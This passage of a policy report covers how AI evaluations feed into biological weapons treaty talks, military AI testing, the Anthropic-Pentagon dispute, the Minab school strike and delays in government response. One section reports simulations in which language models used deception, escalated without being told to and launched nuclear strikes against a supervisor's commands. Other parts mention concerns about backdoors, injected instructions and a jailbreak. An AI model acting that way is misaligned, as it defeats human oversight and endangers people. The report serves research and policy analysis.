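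The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 has no organisation like the OPCW and no formal system of verification. Governments began negotiating a legally binding addition in the 1990s, but the talks ended in 2001 after the United States indicated that it could not accept the result. The convention has a small Implementation Support Unit, an annual meeting of its members and a review conference every five years. The review conference must take new science into account, but no permanent group of scientists does preparatory work for it.

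Even the annual meeting has hardly functioned since 2022. According to Richard Guthrie, who reports from the conference rooms in Geneva, Russia objected to the terms for observers' participation, so the members could not adopt rules of procedure and took only the formal decisions needed for the next year's meetings (*Closure of WG7, some reflections*, CBW Events, 2025).

A government can still submit a working paper, bring an expert to speak or hold a side event. Britain, for example, could circulate UK AISI's finding that AI models help non-experts write feasible protocols for recreating a virus, but nobody would be responsible for checking the finding or explaining it to delegations that have no virologist.

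The August 2026 talks on strengthening the Biological Weapons Convention show how haphazard this is. CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) records that when the talks opened, the only working paper was an Iranian one on attacks against medical and biological facilities. AI came up because the chair, the Brazilian ambassador Frederico Meyer, raised it. According to the United Nations transcript, he cited "recent reports" that researchers had used AI to design viruses not previously seen in nature, and warned of a gap between such abilities and governments' capacity to understand them. No expert body had advised the delegates on how significant the reports were.

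### The proposed two-part mechanism

In 2022 the BWC's review conference decided that the convention should have a mechanism for scientific advice. It left the design to a Working Group open to all member states, with 60 days of substantive meetings over four years. The BWC Working Group's *Draft final report of the Working Group* (2025), which the chair circulated that October, divides the advisory work between a large body and a small one.

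| | Review Group | Reporting Committee |
|---|---|---|
| Members | One expert from each state that nominates one | 25 experts, chosen by the review conference |
| Meetings each year | One, lasting four days | Two, lasting three days each |
| Task | A broad review of the year's topics | A report with findings and recommendations |

The large group lets every country take part, while the small committee can discuss the science in more depth. Members of both would serve as individual experts. For a narrow question, states could also create a temporary working group of up to 15 people, whose chair could invite specialists from industry and research institutes. A developer or testing institute would most naturally present its results to this group. The draft would add three full-time posts to the support unit.

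Under the October 2025 timetable, the Review Group would meet within 90 days of the annual meeting in December, and the Reporting Committee would meet twice later in the year and report to the next annual meeting. A test result published in January on a topic already under study could reach governments in about 11 months. If the topic was new, the states might not assign it until that December and would get the report a year later, almost two years after the test. By then, developers would have replaced the tested model several times. A temporary working group might be quicker, but under the draft a single written objection could block its creation.

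### Three sessions without agreement

The Working Group met from 8 to 12 December 2025 hoping to adopt its final report. It reached page 21 of a 29-page draft, and states had formally agreed on about half of the text. Guthrie found much of the week repetitive. Iran kept proposing amendments for positions that no other delegation had supported in earlier sessions, and a few countries pressed for consensus in every activity the report would set up.

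Delegates spent almost all of the last day on a separate mechanism for international cooperation and assistance. This also affected scientific advice, because the two are negotiated together. Many countries want help with peaceful biology as part of any deal to strengthen the convention, so a dispute over who may pay into an assistance fund can delay a scientific advisory committee.

In February 2026 the delegates discussed the science mechanism in detail. They agreed that the Reporting Committee should have "up to 25" members, but not how to appoint them. One popular idea was for the mechanism's chair to compile a list of members for the review conference to approve. But the chair would have to start the list before the conference, and the mechanism would not exist until the conference created it. CBW Events' *Slow progress at the Eighth Session and some reflections on science advice* (2026)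 suggests a one-off arrangement for the first appointments.

Delegates also could not agree on how to replace an expert who leaves, how to guarantee independence, or how to set up temporary working groups. If the departing expert's government names the replacement, the seat may seem to belong to that government. By the end of the session, states had formally or informally agreed 75% of the text, up from about 60% at the start of the week, according to CBW Events' *The closure of the Eighth Session and some reflections* (2026). Guthrie thought few people in the room had any experience of scientific advice, because diplomats who had learned about it before 2022 had since moved to other posts.

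When the group met again from 17 to 21 August, Meyer set aside the two hardest questions, which were whether the new bodies must decide everything by consensus and whether the annual meeting could take decisions or only the review conference could. He hoped to move quickly through the paragraphs that delegations had already accepted in informal talks, but several countries withdrew their agreement on the first day.

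According to the transcript of the United Nations' *4th Meeting, 9th Session of the Working Group*, the United States wanted to keep a paragraph on verification in the report open because of concerns about legally binding measures. Russia responded by withholding its agreement to several paragraphs on scientific advice until the verification paragraph was settled. These included the paragraph on choosing the advisory mechanism's chair, which nobody in the exchange claimed was wrong.

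Delegates at the same meeting spent a long time discussing who should receive the experts' reports. Russia and Iran wanted the recommendations to go to the review conference. The United States, supported by France and Germany, proposed annual reports to the annual meeting. The British delegate objected that a mechanism for advising on emerging science would lose much of its value if it saved up five annual reports before delivering them. For AI, the reporting schedule is the most important detail of the design, because a report on the chatbots of 2022, delivered in 2027, would describe models that had failed at most of the tasks their successors can do.

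A smaller group led by Pakistan found a compromise the next day. The Review Group will report to states every year, and the review conference will receive a compilation covering all five years. NTI's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) describes this as measurable progress. Delegates also agreed on how to replace experts who leave. According to the United Nations transcript of the last day, Russia accepted that text only without a reference to the annual meeting. The final wording lets states consult informally instead.

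The United States was also alone in rejecting wording that called for a fair geographical spread of experts and a balance of men and women, which most of the other speakers wanted. The objection could reduce support for the mechanism, even though it has little to do with biology or AI. A committee drawn mainly from rich countries would find it harder to persuade other countries that a finding about American or Chinese models was impartial.

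By the end of August, states had agreed, formally or informally, on 93.5% of the text. This overstates their progress, because the remaining text includes the questions Meyer had set aside, and any state can still reject the whole text. Italy's ambassador, Leonardo Bencini, who presided over the 2022 conference, was optimistic but warned that the process risked "imploding" if it failed. CBW Events reports that some delegates have begun to wonder about using another forum, and suggests the 1925 Geneva Protocol, which bans the use of biological weapons, as an obvious choice.

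As of 5 December 2026, there is still no agreement. UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, lists the tenth session for 7 to 11 December, the last five days in the Working Group's mandate. The annual meeting follows on 14 to 16 December and is due to set the dates of the 2027 review conference, which would have to approve the mechanism. Meyer has proposed interim steps so that the new bodies can start soon after the review conference rather than wait for the next one in 2032. If those steps succeed and the October 2025 timetable holds, the first report could reach governments around the end of 2028.

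### Results in a form that diplomats can use

RAND's Risk Index Observatory turns technical assessments of AI tools made for biology, such as programs that design proteins, into risk grades. A score on a virology test means little to someone who doesn't know the questions or how a virologist would do. The aim is to identify the most dangerous capabilities early without restricting responsible research in general. UNIDIR included the Observatory in an event for delegates during the August session.

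Grades suit this convention because its members have argued for decades about technology transfers. Importing countries resent being refused equipment and knowledge, while exporting countries insist on their right to refuse. A ban on "AI for biology" would revive that argument at once. A list that puts most tools in the lower grades would let states discuss special care for a few without restricting the rest.

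But a grade requires judgements that a raw score does not, about how much weight to give a tool's power, its availability and the skill needed to use it. A government that distrusts RAND, an American organisation that works for the US government, could dismiss the grade unless it can inspect the criteria and apply them itself. The grades also need regular revision. An advisory committee could use such an index as a starting point, have experts from several regions grade the same tools separately, and then discuss where their grades differed.

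Another project presented at the event tested possible treaty measures. The nonprofit VERTIC and King's College London mapped hypothetical routes from obtaining an agent to making a weapon, and listed what an outsider might observe at each step. They then checked whether the convention's existing confidence-building measures, under which states exchange information about their biological activities, would reveal those signs, and found important gaps. The method could also show where AI makes a step harder to observe, for instance by letting a small team do work that once needed a large one.

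### The two worldwide reviews of AI

Diplomats can also use general reviews of the science. The International AI Safety Report 2026, by Bengio and colleagues, is the most useful because governments from rival blocs nominated members of its advisory panel. It acknowledges that the evidence is weak, because tests before release do not reliably predict how useful or dangerous a model will be in practice and developers keep much of the relevant information to themselves. A negotiator can cite the report to show that the uncertainty is real and not one government's excuse for delay. However, it was not written to assess compliance with a particular treaty, and no treaty body has to consider it.

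The UN General Assembly created a separate body in August 2025, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. Its 40 members serve in a personal capacity and produce an annual summary of the research. Its founding resolution limits its work to the non-military domain, so it cannot assess AI in weapons or command systems. Misuse of a public chatbot by a criminal group seems to fall within its scope, but a state's weapons programme does not. The restriction makes some sense as a way to win wide support. But it leaves no UN panel covering the whole subject, even though a model that helps a terrorist with virology might also help a government laboratory.

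### Secrecy, consensus and distrust

These bodies cannot see much of the best evidence, because the US government classifies some of its tests and companies keep dangerous details and test questions private. An international committee with members from dozens of countries is poorly suited to keeping such secrets. Under the October 2025 draft, experts would be asked for assurances of confidentiality where appropriate, but an American official would be very unlikely to share classified results on that basis.

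A committee could do much of its work without the secret details. It mainly needs to know the type of test, the number of participants, the comparison group and the result, all of which Active Site published for its trial.

Consensus is a different kind of obstacle because it gives every state a veto. If each of 100 delegations had an independent 1% chance of objecting to a paragraph, there would be a 63% chance of at least one objection (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). Even a broadly popular text therefore moves slowly, although real objections are less random and in Geneva came repeatedly from a few countries. The talks on autonomous weapons also require consensus. AP's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots* (2026) reports that they ended in November with an agreement to continue until 2028.

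Defenders of consensus argue that cooperation between states rests on it. A treaty loses force if the countries it most needs to bind feel outvoted. This supports requiring consensus on obligations much more strongly than requiring it on experimental findings. The October draft applies the consensus rule to the experts as well, but requires their reports to include minority views, so a dissenting scientist could record an objection instead of blocking the report. UNIDIR reports that speakers at the August event for delegates thought recording dissent openly in a final report was legitimate and often more useful.

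Distrust of a rival's tests may be the hardest problem. In 1959 the Soviet Union refused to consider American seismic data, saying that the instruments differed from those the experts had agreed on. Chinese officials could raise a similar objection to American tests of Chinese models, as could American officials to Chinese tests of American models. Each side would also have reason to suspect that the other had tested its own models leniently.

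Open-weight models would partly solve this problem, because laboratories in Beijing, London and Brasília could run the same test on identical copies and compare results. They would have to agree on the tasks, the tools and the amount of computing, or differences in elicitation would look like bad faith. The comparison would show whether scientists from rival states can reproduce one another's measurements, which negotiators need to know before they rely on any of them. It would not reveal anything about the strongest closed models. The OPCW's group on AI, which had American funding and held a meeting in Shanghai, is some evidence that scientists from rival states could at least meet.

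### The case for strictly advisory bodies

Everyone involved seems to agree that the new mechanism should only advise. The October draft rules out any authority over policy, and speakers at UNIDIR's August event took the same view. The practical argument is that states will not create a body that could bind them. An advisory role also protects the science, because if a finding automatically triggered inspections or export restrictions, governments would have a strong motive to choose compliant experts and fight over its wording. The International Science Council's *Strengthening science and technology under the Biological Weapons Convention* (2025) calls for an independent body of recognised experts that can bring in others as needed. Such experts would be less willing to serve if their work amounted to a negotiation.

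A trial can estimate how much a model helps a novice, but its results cannot determine how much risk a country should accept, or whether a poor country should give up a useful tool because a rich one fears its misuse. Governments are accountable for those choices, and experts would do better to help them ask precise questions. For example, asking at which step AI most helps an untrained person make a biological weapon, compared with the internet, is more useful than asking whether AI can help at all, because the answer points to a particular safeguard.

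Governments can ignore advice, as they did with the arms control impact statements of the 1970s. CAISI's tests also had little apparent influence on the export order of June 2026. Giving scientists a vote would not solve this, but requiring a reply to their reports might help. When the OPCW's board reported to the 2023 review conference, the Director-General published a written response. If the annual meeting of the biological convention had to answer each report in the same way, governments would still decide what to do, but they would have to explain publicly why they had not acted.

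## Tests of AI used inside weapons and command systems

The chemical and biological treaty bodies deal with AI that might help someone make a weapon. Armed forces also build AI into weapons and into the software commanders use to choose targets. For those uses, testers have to examine the whole system and its operators, not only the model. Very few results of such tests are public, so most of what outsiders know comes from the rules for testing, laboratory simulations, and a lawsuit and a missile strike in 2026.

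### Checks before a weapon enters service

Article 36 of Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, requires its parties to check before using a new weapon whether it would break international law in some or all circumstances. The United States never ratified the protocol but carries out similar reviews under its own rules. Lawyers conducting these reviews ask, among other things, whether soldiers can direct the weapon at combatants and not at civilians. They can answer this for an artillery shell largely from its accuracy and blast, but for software that picks targets they need test data on how often it mistakes a bus for a troop carrier, and in what weather.

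The US Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09, Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) sets the US rules for such weapons. It defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further action by an operator. US policy requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" but does not require a person to approve each shot. Senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons twice, before formal development and again before fielding. Testers must show that the weapon works in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts, and must test it again after changes, including those that come from machine learning. Some systems, such as supervised guns that defend a ship or base against a sudden attack, do not need the senior review. The deputy secretary can waive the senior review for an urgent military need, but not the legal review.

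Outsiders cannot tell how strict the senior review is. A Pentagon spokesperson said in March 2019 that no weapon had yet needed one, according to DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023). In 2023 an official said the process had started but he could not say much because it was classified.

President Trump's memorandum of 5 June 2026, NSPM-11, ordered an update of the directive by 3 September and a review every year after that. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* argues for tighter definitions, because people routinely confuse weapons that a human supervises with weapons that attack only what a human has chosen.

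CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* proposes a bigger change, treating the whole "kill chain", the steps from finding a target to striking it, as a weapon system. Software that only recommends targets leaves the attack to a person, so it falls outside the 2023 definition even if that person has only seconds to decide. This gap will matter more as software takes over more steps in the chain. According to a Bloomberg report in NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, unpublished targeting doctrine from April 2026 foresees "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". A Pentagon official replied that a human is always in the loop for critical decisions and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets on its own.

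Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth has shortened the checks for counter-drone systems. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* describes his memorandum of 28 September, which calls for legal reviews within ten days and directs commanders to weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using the weapon. Officials must use test results from other services, and they will give interim approval when tests suggest that the risk is manageable. Sharing results carries little risk if the second user faces the same threat in similar surroundings, but software trained to recognise drones over a desert base may do worse beside a civilian airport. The memorandum allows a repeat safety review if a material change creates new risk, so whether a system is reviewed again for a new location may depend on whether officials count the move as such a change.

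### General model tests and the system in use

Admiral Frank Bradley, who heads US Special Operations Command, has said that people must be confident that AI that chooses targets will "deliver violence only where we intend it to be delivered" (Associated Press, *Trump calls for military to accelerate use of AI while protecting Americans*, 2026).

Many newer military systems contain a commercial general-purpose model. The developer's tests can reveal faults that would persist in any system that uses the model, such as invented facts or a tendency to follow instructions hidden in a document. A model that fails these tests is poorly suited to a command post. But the developer usually cannot test the model with the classified data, display and overworked staff found there.

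The Pentagon therefore runs its own tests. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), in a case about Anthropic's Claude models, explains that the department and cloud providers evaluate each new Claude model before they approve it for operational use. They give it prompts that imitate real tasks and compare its behaviour with baselines and human responses. Anthropic neither runs nor supervises these tests. The tests are closer to actual use than a public benchmark, but they don't measure what officers do with the model's answers.

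Rare errors are especially hard to find. If testers run *n* independent trials and see no failure, they can be 95% confident only that the true failure rate is below about 3/*n*. After 300 trials without a failure, the rate could still be 1%. US forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of their war with Iran in February 2026, and a 1% failure rate would have meant about ten mistaken strikes that day. To be equally confident that the expected number was no more than about one, testers would need about 3,000 trials without a failure in conditions like those of the war.

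Published accuracy figures for systems in service are scarce and hard to interpret. Livingstone (2026), in *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push*, reports that Maven, the Pentagon's main targeting software, identifies objects correctly roughly 60% of the time. The whole process could be much more accurate than this if analysts check what Maven finds, or less accurate than it appears if they trust the results unchecked. Accuracy would also vary with the sensor, the weather and the type of object.

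### Language models in simulated crises

Researchers have tested how general models make decisions about war by having them play governments. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) summarises two such studies. In the more recent one, from 2025, Xu and colleagues tested 12 models, including Claude 3.5, GPT-4o and OpenAI's reasoning models o1 and o3-mini. Models took catastrophic actions and used deception without being told to do either. They even launched nuclear strikes against a supervisor's commands, and stronger reasoning did not reduce the risk.

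The other study, by Rivera and colleagues in 2024, had several language model agents interact. The researchers told each agent that it was a military or foreign policy decision-maker for its country. The agents could send messages, negotiate trade agreements, launch cyberattacks or use nuclear weapons, and another model then described the consequences. The countries differed in traits such as nuclear capability, and the scenarios included invasions and cyberattacks. All five models tested, among them GPT-4, Claude 2 and Llama 2, showed a statistically significant initial escalation. Peaceful actions were more common than escalating ones, but some escalations were sudden and hard to predict, and most of the models occasionally chose violent or nuclear actions.

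These results show that a model can escalate to nuclear war in a fictional crisis without being asked to. They are poor evidence of how often a model in a real headquarters would recommend it. Nothing was at stake in the simulations, and a model that recognises a game may act differently than it would in a real crisis. A model can also choose a nuclear strike only if the researchers include it among the options. In service, a language model would most likely advise an officer, who could ignore its recommendation. A more realistic test would compare officers' decisions in the same crisis with and without a model, much as the uplift trials in biology did with novices.

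Simulations can also miss dangers. If a model chose a nuclear strike in one crisis out of a hundred, ten simulated crises would include no strike about 90% of the time (0.99¹⁰ ≈ 0.90). The tested models are also old by now, and only new tests can show whether their successors are steadier in a crisis or pursue a goal more ruthlessly.

Good tests of foreign policy skill are hard to build. Pozniak and Sania (2026) point out in *The Foreign Policy AI Evaluation Gap* that the range of possible actions is enormous, that governments hide what they want, and that nobody can observe what would have happened after a different decision. People also disagree about what counts as success, because a government may have to trade security against economic advantage. Pozniak and Sania screened 79,954 records, mostly titles and abstracts, from 2018 to April 2026 and found only 12 papers that evaluated AI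 for foreign policy work. Their search would not have found classified studies.

Pozniak and Sania recommend dividing the work into small tasks that testers can mark, and leaving people to combine the results. For example, a foreign ministry could test whether a model finds every obligation in a draft agreement, because the right answer is in the text. The question of whether to sign has no such answer. The approach is practical, but it would miss failures that arise only when several steps combine. Pozniak and Sania also warn that allied governments relying on the same model could all make the same mistake, which their approach would not detect.

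### Anthropic's refusal and the Pentagon's response

In 2026 the reliability of Anthropic's model Claude became part of a public dispute between the company and the Pentagon. US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 Anthropic won an agreement worth up to $200 million. The company's terms for the Pentagon allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. That autumn the Pentagon told Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic kept those two prohibitions and gave up most of its other restrictions.

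On 24 February 2026 Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he would declare it a supply chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without restrictions. Together, the threats implied that Anthropic was both a danger to national security and essential. Anthropic refused. On 27 February Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced the supply chain risk designation.

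Part of the dispute was about what Claude can do reliably. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told the Pentagon that Claude was not yet capable of lethal autonomous warfare, given how grave a mistake could be. He said he based this on the company's training and testing, but the court's summary of his emails has no error rates, so outsiders cannot judge how far short Claude fell. Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns "understandable". The court's account of the negotiations includes no Pentagon test that contradicted Amodei.

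A memorandum by Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, raised a different technical worry: that Anthropic could disable Claude or alter its behaviour during a military operation. It also mentioned hidden "backdoors" and gradual "drift" in the model's behaviour. In the California court, Anthropic presented evidence that it cannot access a model once the Pentagon has deployed it, and that a deployed model does not change by itself. The government did not rebut this evidence, and conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model.

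The rest of the dispute was about authority, which no test could settle. The Pentagon held that the military decides how to fight within the law and that a supplier should have no veto. Michael said Anthropic had suggested that the department call the company in real time if it needed an exception to one of the two prohibitions. A commander has good reason to dislike depending on such a call during a battle. *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, from the America First Policy Institute, which supported the government in court, argues that a supplier able to withhold or alter critical technology creates an operational risk even if it means no harm.

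Anthropic agreed that the department, not private companies, makes military decisions. Anthropic's *Brief of Petitioner* (2026) also accepts that the department may choose its contractors. But the company would not sell Claude for uses it considered unsafe or wrong. Its objection to mass surveillance was largely about values and law. Amodei argued that AI enables forms of surveillance that existing law was not written to address, and this would be just as true of a perfectly reliable model.

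The objection to autonomous weapons depends more on reliability, so it could stop applying as models improve. The two sides could have written a test into the contract and lifted the restriction once a model passed it. They would still have had to agree on who sets the pass mark, but they would have been arguing about something they could measure.

Hegseth relied on two laws, and the courts have reached opposite results on them:

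| | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Who must pose the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| Broadest act covered | To "otherwise subvert" a system | To "otherwise manipulate" it |
| Ruling | Unlawful (federal district court in California, 27 August 2026) | Lawful, by two votes to one (federal appeals court in Washington, 25 September 2026) |

The California court also found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its criticism and had denied it a fair process. The Washington court treated the case as a contract dispute and saw no retaliation. According to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*, the Washington court's main reason was that Anthropic had "manipulated" the product by training Claude not to perform certain tasks, whatever its motives. Judge Henderson dissented, arguing that the word should cover only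 subversive or deceptive acts. The majority's reading is very broad, since other developers also train their models to refuse some requests.

The majority also accepted Hegseth's preference for a "clean break" over a system-by-system review of Claude's uses. Such a review would have been slow and expensive, but it could have shown which uses, if any, carried a real risk.

The exclusion under the second law remains in force. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, predicted that it would probably agree to a rehearing. Other parts of the government continued to deal with Anthropic.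 The NSA reportedly began using Mythos Preview in April, and the Commerce Department issued a separate export order in June.

### The strike on the school at Minab

On 28 February, the day after Trump's announcement, two US Tomahawk missiles hit an elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. They killed more than 150 people, at least 123 of them children, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026). The Pentagon has not published its inquiry, so the fullest account comes from anonymous officials who took part in it.

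People had made the basic mistake years earlier. The school stood on land that had been part of a military compound, and the main intelligence database still listed it as a Revolutionary Guard facility. Satellite images showed separate walls and entrances by 2017 and play markings in 2018. An analyst noticed changes in 2019 but recorded them in a system not connected to the main database.

Planners entered the mislabeled site into Palantir's Maven Smart System, which combines more than 150 kinds of data. The site became one of the recommended targets for the first day. Preparing target lists used to take hours, but with Maven much of the work took minutes. Some staff expected Maven to flag outdated intelligence, though it is unclear why. Palantir says that it is not responsible for the underlying data and that there is no evidence its software was at fault. The Pentagon had also cut its civilian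 protection teams by roughly 90%, and no member of those teams reviewed the site.

The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* notes that the available reporting does not establish that an AI system independently decided to attack the school. David Petraeus, a retired general, said in October that he believed a person made the final decision, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). He may well be right, but a person can approve a target while relying almost entirely on what the software shows.

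Investigators could isolate AI's role only if they knew what the planners would have done with the same bad record but without Maven. They might have struck the school anyway, since the record listed it as military. But a slower process might have given someone time to look at a recent photograph. Haste, staff cuts and the software all affected the decision, and nobody can repeat it with one of them removed. Logs would narrow the possibilities if they recorded which data each recommendation used, how old the data were and how long anyone looked at them.

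The developer of a component may know even less than the investigators. Maven reportedly used Claude at the time, and The Next Web reported in June that Amodei did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in the strike. According to the evidence in the California case, Anthropic cannot see the Pentagon's prompts, so it is plausible that the company did not know.

A test before the war could have measured this weakness. Testers could have given planning teams a list of 200 sites, including ten whose records the testers knew were out of date, and asked them to check it under a wartime deadline, some with Maven and some without. Comparing the share of the ten that each team caught would have shown whether the software made people more or less careful. After the strike, Palantir added functions that re-examine the intelligence behind a target. A person familiar with the work told the Los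 Angeles Times that these functions had already caught some anomalies.

### The UN talks on autonomous weapons

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with 128 parties that covers mines and blinding lasers. Before the November 2026 review conference, a group of government experts had agreed on elements of a possible instrument but not on whether it would be binding, according to Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026).

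The conference ended on 21 November by giving experts two more years to develop the instrument and recommend its legal status. Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* reports that some delegations objected to the word "negotiate", so the mandate uses "develop". About 100 countries wanted binding rules fairly soon. The United States, Russia and Israel opposed the plan, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, and the consensus rule allowed them to block it. The UN secretary-general had wanted a binding instrument by the end of 2026. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, still calls the mandate a "significant achievement" because a binding treaty remains possible, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026).

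Test results appear to have had little influence on this outcome. Reports of the conference describe disputes over law and wording, and mention no weapon tests. Armed forces rarely share such results with rivals. Some of the objections, such as the concern that nobody would be accountable for an attack, also have little to do with error rates.

Evidence would be more useful for the International Committee of the Red Cross's proposal to prohibit unpredictable autonomous weapons, because governments would have to define "unpredictable". One possible measure is how often trained operators are wrong when asked before each trial what the weapon will attack, where and when. Governments could agree on such a method without publishing their own results, although each would then have to trust the others' reports. They have not yet agreed even on a definition of a lethal autonomous weapon system, according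 to the Congressional Research Service (2026).

Compliance would be harder to check than it was for missiles. Fujimoto and Benz note that under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, inspectors measured neutrons to tell the banned SS-20 missile from the similar-looking SS-25, which the treaty allowed. Software has no such physical signature. A drone that waits for a human order can look identical to one that doesn't, and a software update could remove the need for the order.

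### Pledges of human control over nuclear weapons

Several nuclear-armed states have made simpler promises. In 2022 the United States, Britain and France pledged to keep humans in control of all actions critical to "informing and executing" decisions on the use of nuclear weapons. In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use them. The 2022 pledge is broader because it also covers the information that leaders receive. This matters because a president who controls the decision could still order a nuclear strike in response to a false warning from an AI system.

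Neither pledge specifies a test or a way to check compliance. Both seem to rest on a judgement that nobody should delegate this decision to a machine, however well it performs. The crisis simulations support that judgement to some extent, since a model that disobeys its supervisor by launching a nuclear strike plainly should not control one. We can learn much less from them about early warning and communications, where AI is more likely to be used first. The Pentagon's plan for connecting its forces, known as JADC2, uses AI to analyse incoming information and includes an effort to integrate nuclear command and communications.

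For those uses, officials would need to know how often a system raises a false alarm and how duty officers respond to one. Every warning of a nuclear attack so far has been false, and officers have learned to question them. An exercise could usefully test whether they still do when an AI system classifies the warning as real. The United States and Russia would struggle to check such safeguards in each other's forces. New START, the treaty that limited their nuclear warheads, expired in February 2026.

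## The delay between test results and government decisions

The decision lag is the time between the first test result that shows a capability and the government action that depends on it. In June 2026 the US government restricted two Anthropic models three days after their release, but it took about four months from the announcement of Mythos Preview to complete its general framework for reviewing new models. Open-weight models now match closed ones within months, so a government that takes four months to act may leave little time for its action to be useful. A long lag would do little harm if everyone else were years from having the capability.

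### Four parts of the delay

Testers have to run the test, and someone has to get the result to officials. The officials then have to decide what to do, and agencies or companies have to put the decision into effect. In five earlier cases the time divided very unevenly:

| Case | Running the test | Reporting the result | Deciding | Putting it into effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Active Site's laboratory trial | 8 weeks, to 22 August 2025 | 180 days, to 18 February 2026 | No decision publicly tied to it | None |
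| Mythos Preview | Dates not public | Anthropic announced the model on 7 April 2026 | 56 days, to the executive order of 2 June | About 60 days, to the framework of early August |
| Jailbreak of Fable 5 | Dates not public | Dates not public | Order on 12 June, three days after the model's release | 90 minutes |
| GLM-5.2 | 22 days from release, to 8 July | 9 days, to 17 July | No public decision | None |
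| Kimi K3 | 7 days from release, to 23 July | Same day | No public decision | None |

The row for Mythos Preview simplifies the history, because the executive order had other causes and Anthropic knew about the model before April. According to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical post on a personal blog, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei wrote in October that the company had held Mythos back from February to June. If the company already had test results in February, the lag was closer to six months than four.

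Publishing the Active Site trial took much longer than running it. In the Mythos Preview case, the government's own procedures took nearly all the measured time. British and American testers assessed Kimi K3 quickly, and NIST published their assessment four days before Moonshot, the Chinese developer, was due to release the weights. Neither government could stop the release, but defenders had a few days' warning.

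Carrying out a decision can take longer than any other stage. The NSA could issue its December advice on cryptography immediately, but Britain's target date for converting its highest-priority services is still 2031.

A delay of the same length also makes test results more outdated as AI development speeds up. METR, an independent evaluation group, found in November that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. At that rate, models change as much during a four-month delay as they used to in almost eight months.

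### How far open-weight models trail closed ones

Analysts measure how far an open-weight model trails closed models by finding the first closed model that reached the same score and counting the time between the two releases. For example, *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) reports that the weights of Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro became public on 4 November, 64 days after the release of Claude Fable 5.1, which had the same general score.

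CAISI estimated the gap twice, in its May evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro (CAISI, 2026) and in its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026). UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* gives Britain's estimate. The research organisation Epoch AI lists its own estimate in *Open-weight models*, and its figure for hacking skill is in Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*.

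| Published | Source | Open-weight models | Ability | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Epoch AI | Average of leading models | General | About 3 months |
| 1 May 2026 | CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro | General | About 8 months |
| 29 May 2026 | Epoch AI | Average since January | General | 4 months |
| July 2026 | CAISI | GLM-5.2 | General | About 6 months |
| July 2026 | CAISI | GLM-5.2 | Cyber | About 4 months |
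| July 2026 | UK AISI | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro | Cyber | 4 to 7 months |
| October 2026 | Barry | GLM-5.3 | Cyber | 6 to 7 months |
| December 2026 | Raschka | Kimi K3.1 Pro | General | 64 days at release |

In May, CAISI's estimate of how far open models lag behind was twice Epoch AI's. The choice of tests probably explains part of the difference. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, put the gap at eight to ten months on private tests and four to six months on public ones. Private tests are the better guide because developers cannot train on their questions.

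UK AISI's range comes from two kinds of test. On short cyber tasks, GLM-5.2 matched closed models released four months earlier. On simulated networks, it matched one released almost seven months earlier, but the institute considers the network result weaker evidence because it has fewer networks than tasks. Its testers also made no special effort to maximize the open-weight models' performance, so the true gap may be slightly smaller. For open-weight models released between January and September 2025, the institute had measured a gap of six to ten months.

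All these figures are measured from the release or announcement of the closed model. Raschka points out that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models, which would make the real technical gap longer. The shorter figure is the relevant one for defenders who get a new model only when its developer announces it.

### The time left after Mythos Preview

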